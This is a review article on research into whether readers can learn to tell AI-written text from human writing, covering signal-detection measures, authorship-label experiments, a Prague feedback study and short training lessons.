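# Whether readers can be trained to notice AI-written text, and what changes when they stop caring about authorship

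## What it means to notice, to suspect and to care who wrote a text

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an essay, a condolence note or a news story on request. For several years researchers have tested how readers respond to such prose. In some experiments people try to tell it from human writing, with or without training. In others people are told, truly or falsely, who wrote a text, and then rate it. "AI-written text" here means prose whose wording a language model produced. It excludes a person's own prose that a model has corrected or edited, although the two can be hard to separate. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, an article for the University of Kent, Cable describes drafting by hand in a notebook, having ChatGPT transcribe the pages, and approving its copy-edits one at a time. She considers herself the author,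 but expects that a reader who spots an "AI tell" may doubt that she is.

Apologies make a good test case because people expect an apology to come from the person who sends it. In autumn 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign accused dozens of students in a data science course of cheating and received dozens of apologies by email. Vigdor and Ziegler (2025), reporting for The New York Times, quote one of the professors, Karle Flanagan, on the first email: "And I was like, Thank you. They're owning up to it." She began to doubt the apologies after a second and a third arrived, with everybody "sincerely" apologising.

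Flanagan did not wonder whether a model had written the first email, though she certainly minded later that one had. It is unknown whether she could have told from that email alone if someone had asked her, because only the emails' similarity to one another gave them away.

The answers to these questions vary independently. Someone who works with chatbots all day might recognize the email as AI-written at once if asked, yet read it without wondering who wrote it. A colleague who has decided that every polished student email is ChatGPT's work wonders constantly but can't tell which ones are, because students who wrote their own apologies get the same verdict. A columnist in the student newspaper The Daily Illini (2025) made roughly this complaint about the Illinois affair. He or she guessed that half of the emails used AI, and pointed out that the other half could then have come from students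 who wrote "I sincerely apologize" because they had learned that professionals write that way. Some readers can tell, do wonder, and don't mind. Cable mentions AI-generated technical documentation from a colleague that didn't worry her, because it had been checked and was useful.

Caring who wrote a text can also take more than one form, since a reader may think no worse of the sender for using AI and still get less out of the text. In New Zealand, Judge Tom Gilbert received letters of apology from a woman he was sentencing for arson. He asked two AI tools to draft a letter of remorse to a judge, and the results convinced him that a model had produced hers, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*. "I don't think poorly of her for using AI," he said, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*.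 But he also said that a computer-generated letter did not help him judge whether her remorse was genuine, and he took 5% off the sentence for remorse where her lawyer had asked for 10%.

### Hits, false alarms and chance

Researchers need two numbers to measure whether a reader can recognize AI-written text. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the reader calls AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader calls AI-written. The true positive rate means little on its own, because a reader who answers "AI" every time scores 100%.

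Chance performance is the average score a person would get by guessing at random. It is 50% when there are two possible answers and equally many texts of each kind. Short tests make it hard to tell skill from guessing, because someone who guesses at random on ten texts will get seven or more right about one time in six.

Suppose a reader who cannot tell AI-written texts from human ones calls half of each kind AI-written. After a lesson on telltale signs, the same reader calls 80% of each kind AI-written. Given 100 texts of each kind, the reader now catches 80 AI-written texts instead of 50, but also wrongly calls 80 human texts AI-written instead of 50. The reader gets 100 of the 200 texts right both before the lesson (50 of each kind) and after it (80 AI-written and 20 human). The lesson has made the reader more suspicious, meaning readier to call any text AI-written, but no better at telling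 the two kinds apart. With 180 AI-written texts and 20 human ones, this would have been harder to see, because correct answers would have risen from 100 to 148 and the lesson would have looked like a success.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates the ability from the suspicion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method. Imagine that each text leaves the reader with some inner impression of how machine-like it is. AI-written texts leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reader answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a threshold, known as the criterion. Ability is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"), and suspicion is the position of the threshold, written c:

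d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell AI-written text from human-written text. A negative c means the reader leans towards answering "AI".

| Reader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct, equal mix | d′ | c |
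|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious guesser | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Able reader | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Abler but suspicious reader | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81% | 2.00 | −0.50 |

The bottom row is Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example. That reader has a clearly higher d′ than the able reader but scores almost the same percentage because their threshold is too low. With a neutral threshold, the score would be 84%. The percentage of correct answers alone is therefore a poor guide to what training has done.

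*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) studied images rather than text. Its training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have just taught people to answer "AI". The researchers therefore computed both d′ and c. They found that d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in c was small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that the analysts got better at telling the images apart and didn't just become more suspicious. However, d′ is independent of the threshold only if people's impressions of real and AI-generated items both follow a normal curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful.

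People who take a detection test know that some of the texts are AI-written, because the experimenter has told them. Outside the laboratory, the question may never come up. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, developed a theory of lying in which people believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, he writes in *Truth Default Theory*, the thought that perhaps they shouldn't "does not even come to mind". Jeff Hancock, who studies deception at Stanford, applied the idea to AI-written text, as he explains in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023). Readers with a default assumption of human authorship treat a text as human-written because the question of who wrote it never occurs to them. A detection test raises that question from the start, so it cannot measure how common the assumption is, and no formula can correct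 for this.

### Pairs, single texts and switches

Experimenters have put the question to readers in several ways, and the way matters a good deal for the score.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed Czech readers two passages of about 100 words side by side, one by a human author and one by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and asked them to choose the human one. Suspicion has little effect on this task because every reader, however trusting or paranoid, must identify exactly one text per pair as AI-written. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a teaching page on perception experiments, explains that the observer compares two impressions and picks the stronger, which requires no threshold. Readers may still habitually favour one position, such as the text on the left. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which measures how well questioners distinguish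 human answers from AI ones, c represents that sort of habit rather than suspicion of AI.

Judging a single text is closer to ordinary reading, where an email arrives without a human-written version to compare it with. The reader has to decide how machine-like a text must seem before calling it AI-written, so suspicion directly affects the score. Researchers can calculate both the true and false positive rates.

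The same reader should do better on pairs, where they choose wrongly only if the human text seems more machine-like than the AI text. In the theory, the difference between the two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. The expected share of correct choices is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the portion of the normal curve below a value. The more able but suspicious reader in the table should get 92% of pairs right, against 81% of single texts, with no change in ability. A weak reader with a neutral threshold who gets 60% of single texts right should get 64% of pairs right.

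Converting all published scores in this way would be risky. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the √2 rule sometimes fails when people must tell two kinds of thing apart, as readers of AI-written text do. A direct check would give readers the same texts both singly and in pairs. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, used both tasks in one study, but showed general-interest and science texts singly and social media comments in pairs. They thought the side-by-side view had probably helped, and knew of no earlier work that had tested the same material both ways.

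Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, tested detection with a game. A player sees the opening sentence of a ten-sentence passage and knows that a person wrote it. Further sentences appear one at a time, and at some point a language model may take over and write the rest. The player stops the round at the sentence that seems to be the model's first. Stopping at exactly the right place earns five points, and each sentence of delay takes one point off. Stopping too early earns nothing, so the game penalizes players who are quick to suspect. Random guessing finds the exact sentence 10% of the time and averages 1.31 points a round. Some students found that they could collect points by always choosing the last sentence, and Dugan and colleagues had to filter them out.

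A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on pairs, but five times the guessing rate in the switching game. The experiments also differ in language, genre, readers and the model that wrote the texts, and Milička and colleagues call the existing studies "incomparable in almost every aspect". A rise in scores between groups who did the same task in one experiment is much safer evidence than a gap between two experiments.

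### Changing only the label

None of these tasks measures whether readers care who wrote a text. To measure that, experimenters attach an authorship label, a statement that a human or an AI wrote the text, and see whether readers' opinions change. Giving one group a human story labeled as human and another group an AI-written story labeled as AI cannot separate the label's effect from differences between the stories. If the human story averages 5 out of 7 and the AI-written one 4, the label may have lowered the AI-written story's rating by a point, or that story may simply be duller. It could also be the better story by a point, with the label lowering its rating by two.

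*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) argues that much of the evidence on attitudes to AI work has this weakness, and uses a label-only design instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story and was randomly assigned to see "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or no label above it. Because the same stories appear under every label, a difference in average ratings too large to be sampling luck must come from the label. A drop in ratings caused by the AI label is a disclosure penalty.

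The design requires some false labels (J. Taylor wrote neither story), so it depends on readers believing them. Leaving the line out is not quite a neutral condition, as Todasco and Cesare concede, because it removes any mention of an author. And because the experiment used only AI-written stories, it can't show whether the AI label would have the same effect on a story that a person wrote. Researchers can test that by varying the true source and the label separately, as in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), where participants judged relationship advice from people and from a language model under a human or an AI label. In its second experiment, the label appeared on every page with an icon so that readers would be less likely to miss it.

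Any label identifies a text's author before readers have asked who wrote it. People who rate a story lower when it is labeled as AI-written care about authorship once they are told, but they might never have wondered about it without the label.

### Habituation and desensitisation

Readers who meet AI-written text every day may come to react to it less. One psychological term for this is habituation, which means responding less to a repeated stimulus for reasons other than tired senses or muscles. The response can return in a new setting. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, give the example of someone who no longer notices the ticking of a bedside clock, but is kept awake by it when they spend a night on the sofa with the clock beside them.

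Desensitisation usually refers to emotional reactions to something unpleasant. *Desensitized gamers?*, a study of violent video games, describes it as a weaker emotional reaction to sights that were distressing at first. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, investigators said that their distress faded with repetition and returned only with novel content, and two participants were uneasy about the change. Calling readers desensitised means that repeated exposure has weakened their response and that the text still warrants it. Calling them habituated does not imply that second judgement. Readers may instead have sensibly adjusted, or may never have thought about authorship. Both terms also imply that the response used to be stronger, which an experimenter cannot know from testing readers only once.

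## The Prague experiment: learning from immediate feedback

People who suspect that an email or an article is AI-written seldom find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to correct a bad rule of thumb. In early 2025, four researchers at Charles University in Prague tested what happens when readers get the answer immediately (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). They showed 254 native Czech speakers a series of paired passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. About half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair which passage was which, while the others learned their results only at the end. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, published in PLOS ONE in October 2025, reports the same data as the team's May preprint, which was mentioned earlier as an example of a test with pairs.

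The human passages came from Koditex, a collection of Czech texts published in 2018, too early for a chatbot to have written any of them. It covers many kinds of language, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and asked it to continue in the same language, manner and style, without worrying about factual accuracy. They took about 100 words each from the model's continuation and the real one, trimmed both to whole sentences, and removed differences in formatting and quotation marks. This produced 672 pairs in which both passages continue the same opening.

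Each participant judged 17 of these pairs, picked at random, plus three unscored pairs with an easy question about the topic to catch people who weren't reading. For every pair, participants chose the passage that was easier to read, then the one they thought a person had written, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In the feedback group, the screen then showed the correct label for each passage and the participant's success rate. Nobody told the participants what to look for, whereas other researchers have tried teaching with tips and worked examples.

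### How much readers improved

Readers with feedback chose correctly in 65.1% of pairs (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), and readers without it in 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%). Over 17 pairs, that is about eleven right answers instead of nine and a half. Growing suspicion cannot explain the gap, because the test used pairs. The readers with feedback were probably not much better from the start, since they were assigned to receive it at random. However, the researchers dropped 33 of the original 291 participants for failing the attention questions, which came after the random assignment. If feedback affected who paid attention, the remaining groups may not be perfectly comparable.

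If feedback teaches people something, their answers should also improve during the session. To check this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each group. The model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With feedback, the log-odds rose by 0.053 per trial (0.027 to 0.079). Without feedback, they changed by −0.012 per trial (−0.034 to 0.010), which is indistinguishable from no change.

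A rise of 0.053 sounds tiny, but it adds up. Each trial multiplies the odds by e^0.053, or about 1.05, and 16 further trials multiply them by about 2.3. For a reader who starts with a 55% chance of being right:

starting odds = 0.55 / 0.45 ≈ 1.22

final odds = 1.22 × e^(16 × 0.053) ≈ 2.85

final chance = 2.85 / (1 + 2.85) ≈ 74%

The two ends of the confidence interval for the learning rate give final chances of about 65% and 81%.

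These numbers, including the 74% score, were calculated from the fitted model, not measured. The model assumes the log-odds rise by the same amount with every pair. The measured averages varied a good deal because each was based on only about 127 answers. Milička and colleagues think the steep rise right after the first trial may be noise, though the feedback group stayed ahead throughout the second half. Somewhat reassuringly, the calculated curve passes through 65% at its midpoint, in line with the group's average.

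Another 17 pairs at the same rate would take this reader to about 88%, but it would be unwise to assume that the rate would hold, because readers may run out of things to learn or get tired. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that accuracy on news texts rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, and they attribute the fall to fatigue. This evidence is weak because about 98% of their texts were AI-written, so a reader could have improved just by becoming more suspicious. Their counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants judging at least five texts each would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the reported total is 2,318.

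### Misplaced confidence and mistaken cues

The readers without feedback were least accurate when they felt most confident. At the top of the confidence scale, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. In the fitted model, their odds of being right fell by about 13% with each step up in confidence. Other things being equal, a reader who was right 60% of the time at the lowest confidence would be right only about 40% of the time at the highest. If the same pattern held for teachers, one who followed up only the cases that felt certain would be acting on their least accurate judgements, although judging pairs of Czech passages is very different from judging student essays.

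The table compares the two groups' results. A positive number means the odds of a correct answer went up. Because the researchers modelled the groups separately, the last column shows the difference between the two estimates divided by its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors. Values above about 2 would seldom arise by chance.

| Change in log-odds of a correct answer | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference ÷ standard error |
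|---|---|---|---|
| Each further trial | 0.053 (0.027 to 0.079) | −0.012 (−0.034 to 0.010) | 3.8 |
| Each step up in confidence | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) | −0.14 (−0.23 to −0.04) | 3.2 |
| Human passage seemed easier to read | 1.22 (0.68 to 1.76) | 2.06 (1.64 to 2.49) | 2.4 |
| AI passage more static, per unit | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.29) | 0.30 (0.13 to 0.47) | 1.6 |
| AI passage more formal and prepared, per unit | 0.28 (−0.02 to 0.58) | 0.33 (0.07 to 0.59) | 0.3 |

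Feedback clearly removed the harmful link between confidence and error, but it is less clear that it created a link between confidence and accuracy. Confident readers with feedback scored well in the raw averages, but the interval for the model's estimate just includes zero. Average confidence was about the same with feedback (4.2) as without (4.3), and showed no clear trend during the session. Readers with feedback were less often sure of a wrong answer, but the end of the preprint's full title, "or at least learn when they can't", is a little misleading if it suggests that they became more doubtful.

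Participants in both groups were sometimes sure of wrong answers partly because they tended to assume that the easier passage to read was the human one. In fact, they found the AI-written passage easier in about 70% of pairs. A reader who always applied this assumption would have got about 30% of pairs right, while one who always called the harder passage human would have got about 70%, which is higher than the feedback group's average. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to distrust this single cue.

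This may also explain why several participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong. Among 127 people guessing, a few will do very badly by chance, but the feedback group had no such cluster, and Milička and colleagues suspect that the low scorers in the group without feedback were sticking to a faulty strategy. If so, they could perceive a difference between the passages but had reversed the labels. They would then have less to learn than readers who perceive no difference, and a few corrections might be enough.

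Readers with feedback did not completely give up the readability belief. Their odds of a correct answer were still 3.4 times higher when the human passage was the easier one, compared with 7.9 times for readers without feedback. The estimate includes the early pairs, so it may understate how much the belief had weakened by the end of the session. The procedure may also have exaggerated the belief in both groups, because participants judged which passage was easier to read immediately before deciding which one was human.

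The evidence about style is weaker. The researchers scored every passage on eight dimensions of Czech style, which earlier work had derived from 121 linguistic features. One dimension, for example, runs from "static" passages, which have many nouns, to "dynamic" ones, which have many verbs. Readers without feedback did better when the AI-written passage was the more static, prepared, cohesive or wide-ranging of the two. That suggests they expected AI to write like an official report and were misled when it didn't. Among readers with feedback, none of these four effects was statistically significant, and Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback had taught these readers not to treat such features as decisive.

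But an effect can lose significance without changing much. For static style, the gap between the groups is only 1.6 times its standard error, so feedback may have corrected this expectation or may have done little. For prepared style, the two estimates are nearly identical, so there is no sign of correction. The evidence that feedback corrected confidence is much stronger, and the evidence for readability is somewhere in between.

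Before the test, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that AI produces grammatically correct texts. Among readers without feedback, each additional point of agreement went with 26% higher odds of a correct answer. GPT-4o's Czech was largely grammatical, so readers who expected mistakes would often have picked the wrong passage. The link was absent in the feedback group, perhaps because those readers soon saw how few mistakes the AI-written passages contained.

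### Whether the skill would last and carry over

The experiment took place in a single sitting. The researchers did not retest anyone later, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts.

It is also unknown whether the training carries over to other models. The same version of GPT-4o wrote every AI passage, with the same instruction and at a setting that makes it pick the most likely next word almost every time. This probably made the passages more uniform than the AI-written text people meet elsewhere, which comes from many models and instructions. The readers may have learned what AI-written prose is like in general, or only what this model's Czech is like under these conditions. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, and found that accuracy averaged about 59% but varied with the model and the genre. *Stylometry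 can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* compared seven models in Japanese and found that readers tended to mistake public comments written by OpenAI's more advanced model o1 for human writing. Neither result concerns trained readers, but both make it risky to assume that practice on one model would help with another.

Genre may limit the skill in a similar way. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) asked Czech readers to judge whether poems were written by a human or AI. The study shares two researchers with the Prague experiment. Readers were right 45.8% of the time, which the researchers treat as chance. If readers can't use any difference between human and AI poems to tell them apart, feedback can't improve their judgments.

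The researchers did not test anyone on single texts either. By the conversion described earlier, readers with a neutral threshold who get 65% of pairs right should get about 61% of single texts right, and those who get 55% of pairs right should get about 54%. The advantage from feedback would shrink from ten percentage points to about seven, if the conversion holds here. Participants also knew that exactly one passage in each pair was AI-written, but someone reading a job application has no such guarantee. The experiment did not measure a false positive rate, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a trained reader would wrongly accuse an honest applicant.

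The participants were not typical readers. Their average age was 24, almost all reported a university degree, and most came from a psycholinguistics laboratory's pool of volunteers and students earning course credit. People with less practice at close reading might learn more slowly, or might have more room to improve. Frequent users of language models in this sample were no more accurate than others.

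### Other attempts to teach by feedback

An earlier attempt to train readers with feedback had failed. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 1,000 people to judge 12 freelancers' online profiles and told half of them after each profile whether they were right. Those with feedback scored 51.2%, no better than the rest. The short session is not enough to explain this. Readers who started at 50% and learned at the Prague rate would have averaged about 57% over 12 profiles. With some 6,000 judgements in the feedback group, a gain of that size would have been hard to miss.

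A more likely explanation is that there was less to learn. The AI-written profiles came from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on more than 37,000 real profiles from the same website, so they probably resembled the human profiles more closely than GPT-4o's continuations resembled the Czech authors' writing. Still, some differences remained. Across the study's three main experiments, a simple rule that flagged profiles other people had marked as nonsensical or repetitive correctly identified profiles as human or AI-written 58.8% of the time. Readers did not learn to use those cues from twelve rounds of feedback. Seeing a human-written and an AI-written passage side by side, with the labels revealed, may make such differences much easier to notice.

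Feedback might also work by keeping people interested, since a running score makes a repetitive task more like a game. The guessing game of Dugan and colleagues gives this idea some support. All players saw the true answer after each round, but only those who also had a detailed guide and earned course credit for their points improved. Because these players had both, it is impossible to know whether the guide or the credit made the difference. Motivation probably doesn't fully explain the Prague results, because extra effort alone would not lead people to rely less on readability. Jakesch and colleagues also found that offering a cash bonus for accurate judgements of dating profiles made no difference.

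More recent evidence suggests much slower learning. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues showed volunteers single posts of 50 to 250 words. Half were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and half were rewrites by GPT-5.4, which was told to sound like an authentic Reddit user and avoid familiar giveaways such as too many dashes. Every post came with a list of hints, and the website revealed the true author after every judgement. In the first phase, 2,452 people made 21,263 judgements and were right 51.3% of the time. They labelled 41.2% of the AI-written posts as AI-written, but also 38.8% of the human ones. They could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.06) and leaned towards answering "human".

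In the second phase, with 693 people and new sets of hints, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.009 per trial (0.005 to 0.013), about a sixth of the Prague rate. At that pace, 16 further trials would take a reader from 55% to about 58%, compared with 74% at the Prague rate. The two confidence intervals do not overlap, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. In the second phase, the posts appeared one at a time, in English, and came from a newer model told to disguise itself. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and some continued well past 17 trials, so rapid early learning followed by a plateau would also produce a shallow slope. Because everyone received feedback, the small rise may reflect only growing familiarity with the task. The hints made a far bigger difference than practice did, with estimated accuracy ranging from 51.0% with the least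 helpful set to 63.7% with the most helpful.

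## Short lessons and a guessing game: training with tips and examples

A forum moderator is unlikely to sit through dozens of practice trials to get better at recognising AI-written posts, so a few tips and worked examples would be more practical. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested such a lesson on people judging medical advice. They asked whether members of health forums could identify AI-written replies themselves, and whether training or personal experience of an illness would help.

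### Three practice replies and three test replies

The experiment had 252 participants in the UK and varied three things: whether people received the lesson, whether they had lived experience of a condition, and whether the advice concerned diabetes or back pain. This gave eight groups of about 30 people each. "Lived experience" included living with someone who had the condition, so it is a rough measure of expertise.

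The human replies came from a Reddit forum where moderators verify the credentials of medical professionals. For the AI-written replies, the researchers gave similar questions to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and told it to answer as a doctor on an online forum. They deleted disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", which would have revealed that a reply was AI-written.

Everyone started by judging three replies on other medical topics, two of them AI-written. Trained participants then learned whether they were right and saw an annotated copy of each reply. In one example, the notes marked redundant hedging, a repeated passage, and details copied from the question. Untrained participants saw no answers or notes, so any advantage for the trained group would have to come from the lesson rather than from practice. Each person then judged three new replies.

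Shulman and colleagues found no effect of training or lived experience, and no sign that the two worked better together. They give no test statistic for training. Scores did differ by health condition. Participants averaged 2.02 correct answers out of 3 for back pain (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 2.17) and 1.42 for diabetes (1.27 to 1.57), a difference that would very rarely arise by chance (F(1,243) = 32.05, p < 0.001). People who judged diabetes advice did no better than guessing, which would give an average of 1.5.

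The experiment is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from training, but with only three judgements per person, it could easily have missed a small one. The published interval for the difference between the two conditions extends 0.21 answers out of three, or seven percentage points, either side of the estimate. The trained and untrained groups were about the same size as the two condition groups, so the interval for training should be about as wide. If so, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of ten points, but only a 30% chance of detecting a gain of five.

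The difference between conditions may also have less to do with diabetes than it seems. Each condition had only three questions, with one human-written and one AI-written reply per question. If one or two of the AI-written diabetes replies were unusually convincing, they would lower the average for the whole condition. The statistical test does not allow for this, because it treats the participants, but not the replies, as a sample from a larger population. The diabetes texts were also slightly longer.

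### Warmth as a misleading cue

Participants' comments suggest why they mistook AI-written diabetes replies for human ones. Among comments on AI-written replies, 29 said the diabetes advice showed emotion, compared with one for back pain. Thirteen called the diabetes advice personal or tailored to the question, compared with two for back pain. One participant thought a human had written an AI reply because it seemed "responsive to the patient's concerns". The back pain replies drew more complaints about formal language (16, against 8 for diabetes), missing detail (17 against 6) and repetition (11 against 5).

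People seem to have used much the same rule for back pain and diabetes, that warm replies are human and stiff ones are AI-written. The rule worked for back pain, where the model's replies were stiff, but failed for diabetes, where they were warmer. The notes in the published training example are about redundancy and repetition, so they would not have corrected this mistake. It is unknown whether a warning about warmth would have helped.

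These comments are imperfect evidence of how people decided. Anyone who chose an answer other than "definitely human-written" had to say what would make the reply seem more human. People could answer by asking for more warmth even if they had not considered it when judging.

The choice of model also limits the findings. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and we can't tell from this experiment whether newer models' writing is harder to recognise or has a more distinctive style.

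### An earlier comparison of three lessons

Shulman and colleagues adapted their lesson from an experiment with an older model, GPT-3. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had recruited 1,170 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and given them one of three short lessons:

- **Instructions** told people to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
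- **Examples** gave people three practice texts to judge, followed by the right answer and an explanation.
- **Comparison** showed each of those practice texts beside one from the opposite source, and asked which was AI-written.

Each person then judged five stories, news articles or recipes. The table compares their results with those of 390 people who judged the same texts without a lesson. The false positive rates and d′ are calculated from the published figures, assuming half of the texts were AI-written.

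| Lesson | Correct | True positive rate | False positive rate | d′ | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.0 | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.1 | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.3 | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.1 | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement over no lesson. The gain was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, none of which was significant on its own. The people without a lesson came from the team's previous experiment and were not randomly assigned, so some of the gain could reflect differences between the two groups.

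The comparison lesson mostly made people more suspicious. Compared with untrained readers, they caught 14 percentage points more of the AI-written texts but also wrongly flagged about 10 points more of the human-written ones. Readers who saw examples caught just as many AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only about 4 points more of the human-written ones than untrained readers did. However, they also became much more confident. Their share of "definitely" answers rose by 14 points, while their accuracy rose by 5.

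Examples also changed what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted samples of 150 comments and found that half of the comments from people trained with examples were about the text's content, up from a quarter without training. Comments about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%. This shift was probably sensible, since GPT-3 already wrote fluently, but it evidently did not make people much more accurate.

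Later papers describe these results inconsistently. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) gives 50% as the accuracy after training, but that was the accuracy without training. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) correctly gives about 55% but attributes it to training in general, when only training with examples reached it. Shulman and colleagues write in one place that training did not significantly help and in another that examples did. Both statements have some basis, because the gain from examples was significant for the three genres together but not for any one of them.

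### Practice in the guessing game

In the Real or Fake Text game, players try to stop at the sentence where a model takes over from a human writer. They got far more practice than this. Dugan and colleagues analysed 21,646 rounds played by 241 students from two sections of an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the AI-written text came from versions of GPT-2, which is even older than GPT-3. Players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

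One section received basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for playing for 30 minutes. These students did not improve, with a correlation of −0.06 between rounds played and score. The other section earned credit in proportion to its points and received a guide to typical model errors, with annotated examples and common pitfalls. In this section, the correlation was 0.42. These students also played more, averaging 148 rounds each compared with 46 in the first section.

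Accounts of the study differ on why players improved. According to WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?*, they improved only if they had an incentive, and the article doesn't mention the guide. When Dugan and colleagues announced the results in 2023, team leader Chris Callison-Burch credited "enough examples and explicit instruction". Of the exit survey answers, having read the guide best predicted a student's score. But conscientious students are more likely both to read a guide and to play carefully, so this doesn't show that the guide helped.

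Some of the improvement may have come from players learning to guess later rather than getting better at detection, since late guesses earn more points on average under the game's scoring rules. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 players, but this would not catch players who gradually shifted towards later sentences. Students whose credit depended on points had the most reason to do so.

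The game does provide useful evidence about which cues worked on older models. Players averaged about 2.5 points when their reason for stopping was a common-sense error, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction, but 1.78 when it was bad grammar. A recipe that tells the cook to whisk the eggs before cracking them is a good sign of a weak model, while a spelling mistake is not. Jakesch and colleagues also found that readers were more likely to call an online profile AI-written if it had grammatical mistakes, although such profiles were less likely to be AI-written.

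Advice about common-sense errors may not stay useful for long. Dugan warned in the 2023 announcement that models' errors would continue to change and that people would have to keep training.

### Why some training works better

The training experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Experiment | Answers revealed to each person | Cues supplied | Test material compared with practice | Result |
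|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues | 3 | Yes | Same kind of advice, other topics | No detectable gain |
| Clark and colleagues, examples | 3 | Yes | Same genre and model | 55%, against 50% untrained |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 12 | No | Same task throughout | No gain |
| Milička and colleagues | 17 | No | Same task throughout | 65%, against 55% without feedback |
| Dugan and colleagues, fixed credit | About 46 | Basic instructions only | Same task throughout | No improvement |
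| Dugan and colleagues, credit for points | About 148 | Yes | Same task throughout | Scores rose |

Researchers have tested feedback most directly. It helped the Czech readers but not the people judging freelancers' profiles, so it is sometimes enough. Because the short lessons combined feedback with explanations, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Short lessons may have had weak results because they included too few practice trials. At the rate estimated in the Prague experiment, three answers with feedback would raise a reader's accuracy from 50% to about 54%. That is close to the gain Clark and colleagues found from examples, and Shulman and colleagues would probably have missed a gain that small. But more practice does not reliably improve accuracy, as the students with fixed credit show. Kalashnikova and colleagues also found a learning effect they call practically negligible,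 although their participants contributed an average of 37 usable judgements each. None of these experiments properly tested the effect of the amount of practice by randomly assigning some people to three practice texts and others to thirty or more.

It is also uncertain whether readers do better with cues they discover themselves. Milička and colleagues left participants to find their own cues, and Clark and colleagues worried that pointing out particular features might narrow people's search. Neither experiment compared taught cues with self-discovered ones.

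There is better evidence that tips can work if they are the right ones. In the 2026 trial by Shu and colleagues, estimated accuracy on disguised Reddit posts was far higher with the best set of hints than with the worst. This gap was much larger than the gain from either short lesson, and it came from written guidance about a recent model.

Choosing which signs to teach is difficult. Volunteers at Wikipedia have compiled a guide to signs of AI writing from many thousands of examples. In a passage reproduced in FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025), they caution that human writing can have the same features and that some of the signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. Teaching readers to notice a phrase that people use as often as models do would make them more suspicious without helping them identify AI text.

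The health lesson may have failed because the practice didn't match the test, since a tip about repetition helps only when the test replies repeat themselves. But a mismatch can't fully explain the weak results, because Clark and colleagues matched the genre and the model and still found a gain of only five points. None of these experiments varied only the match between practice and test.

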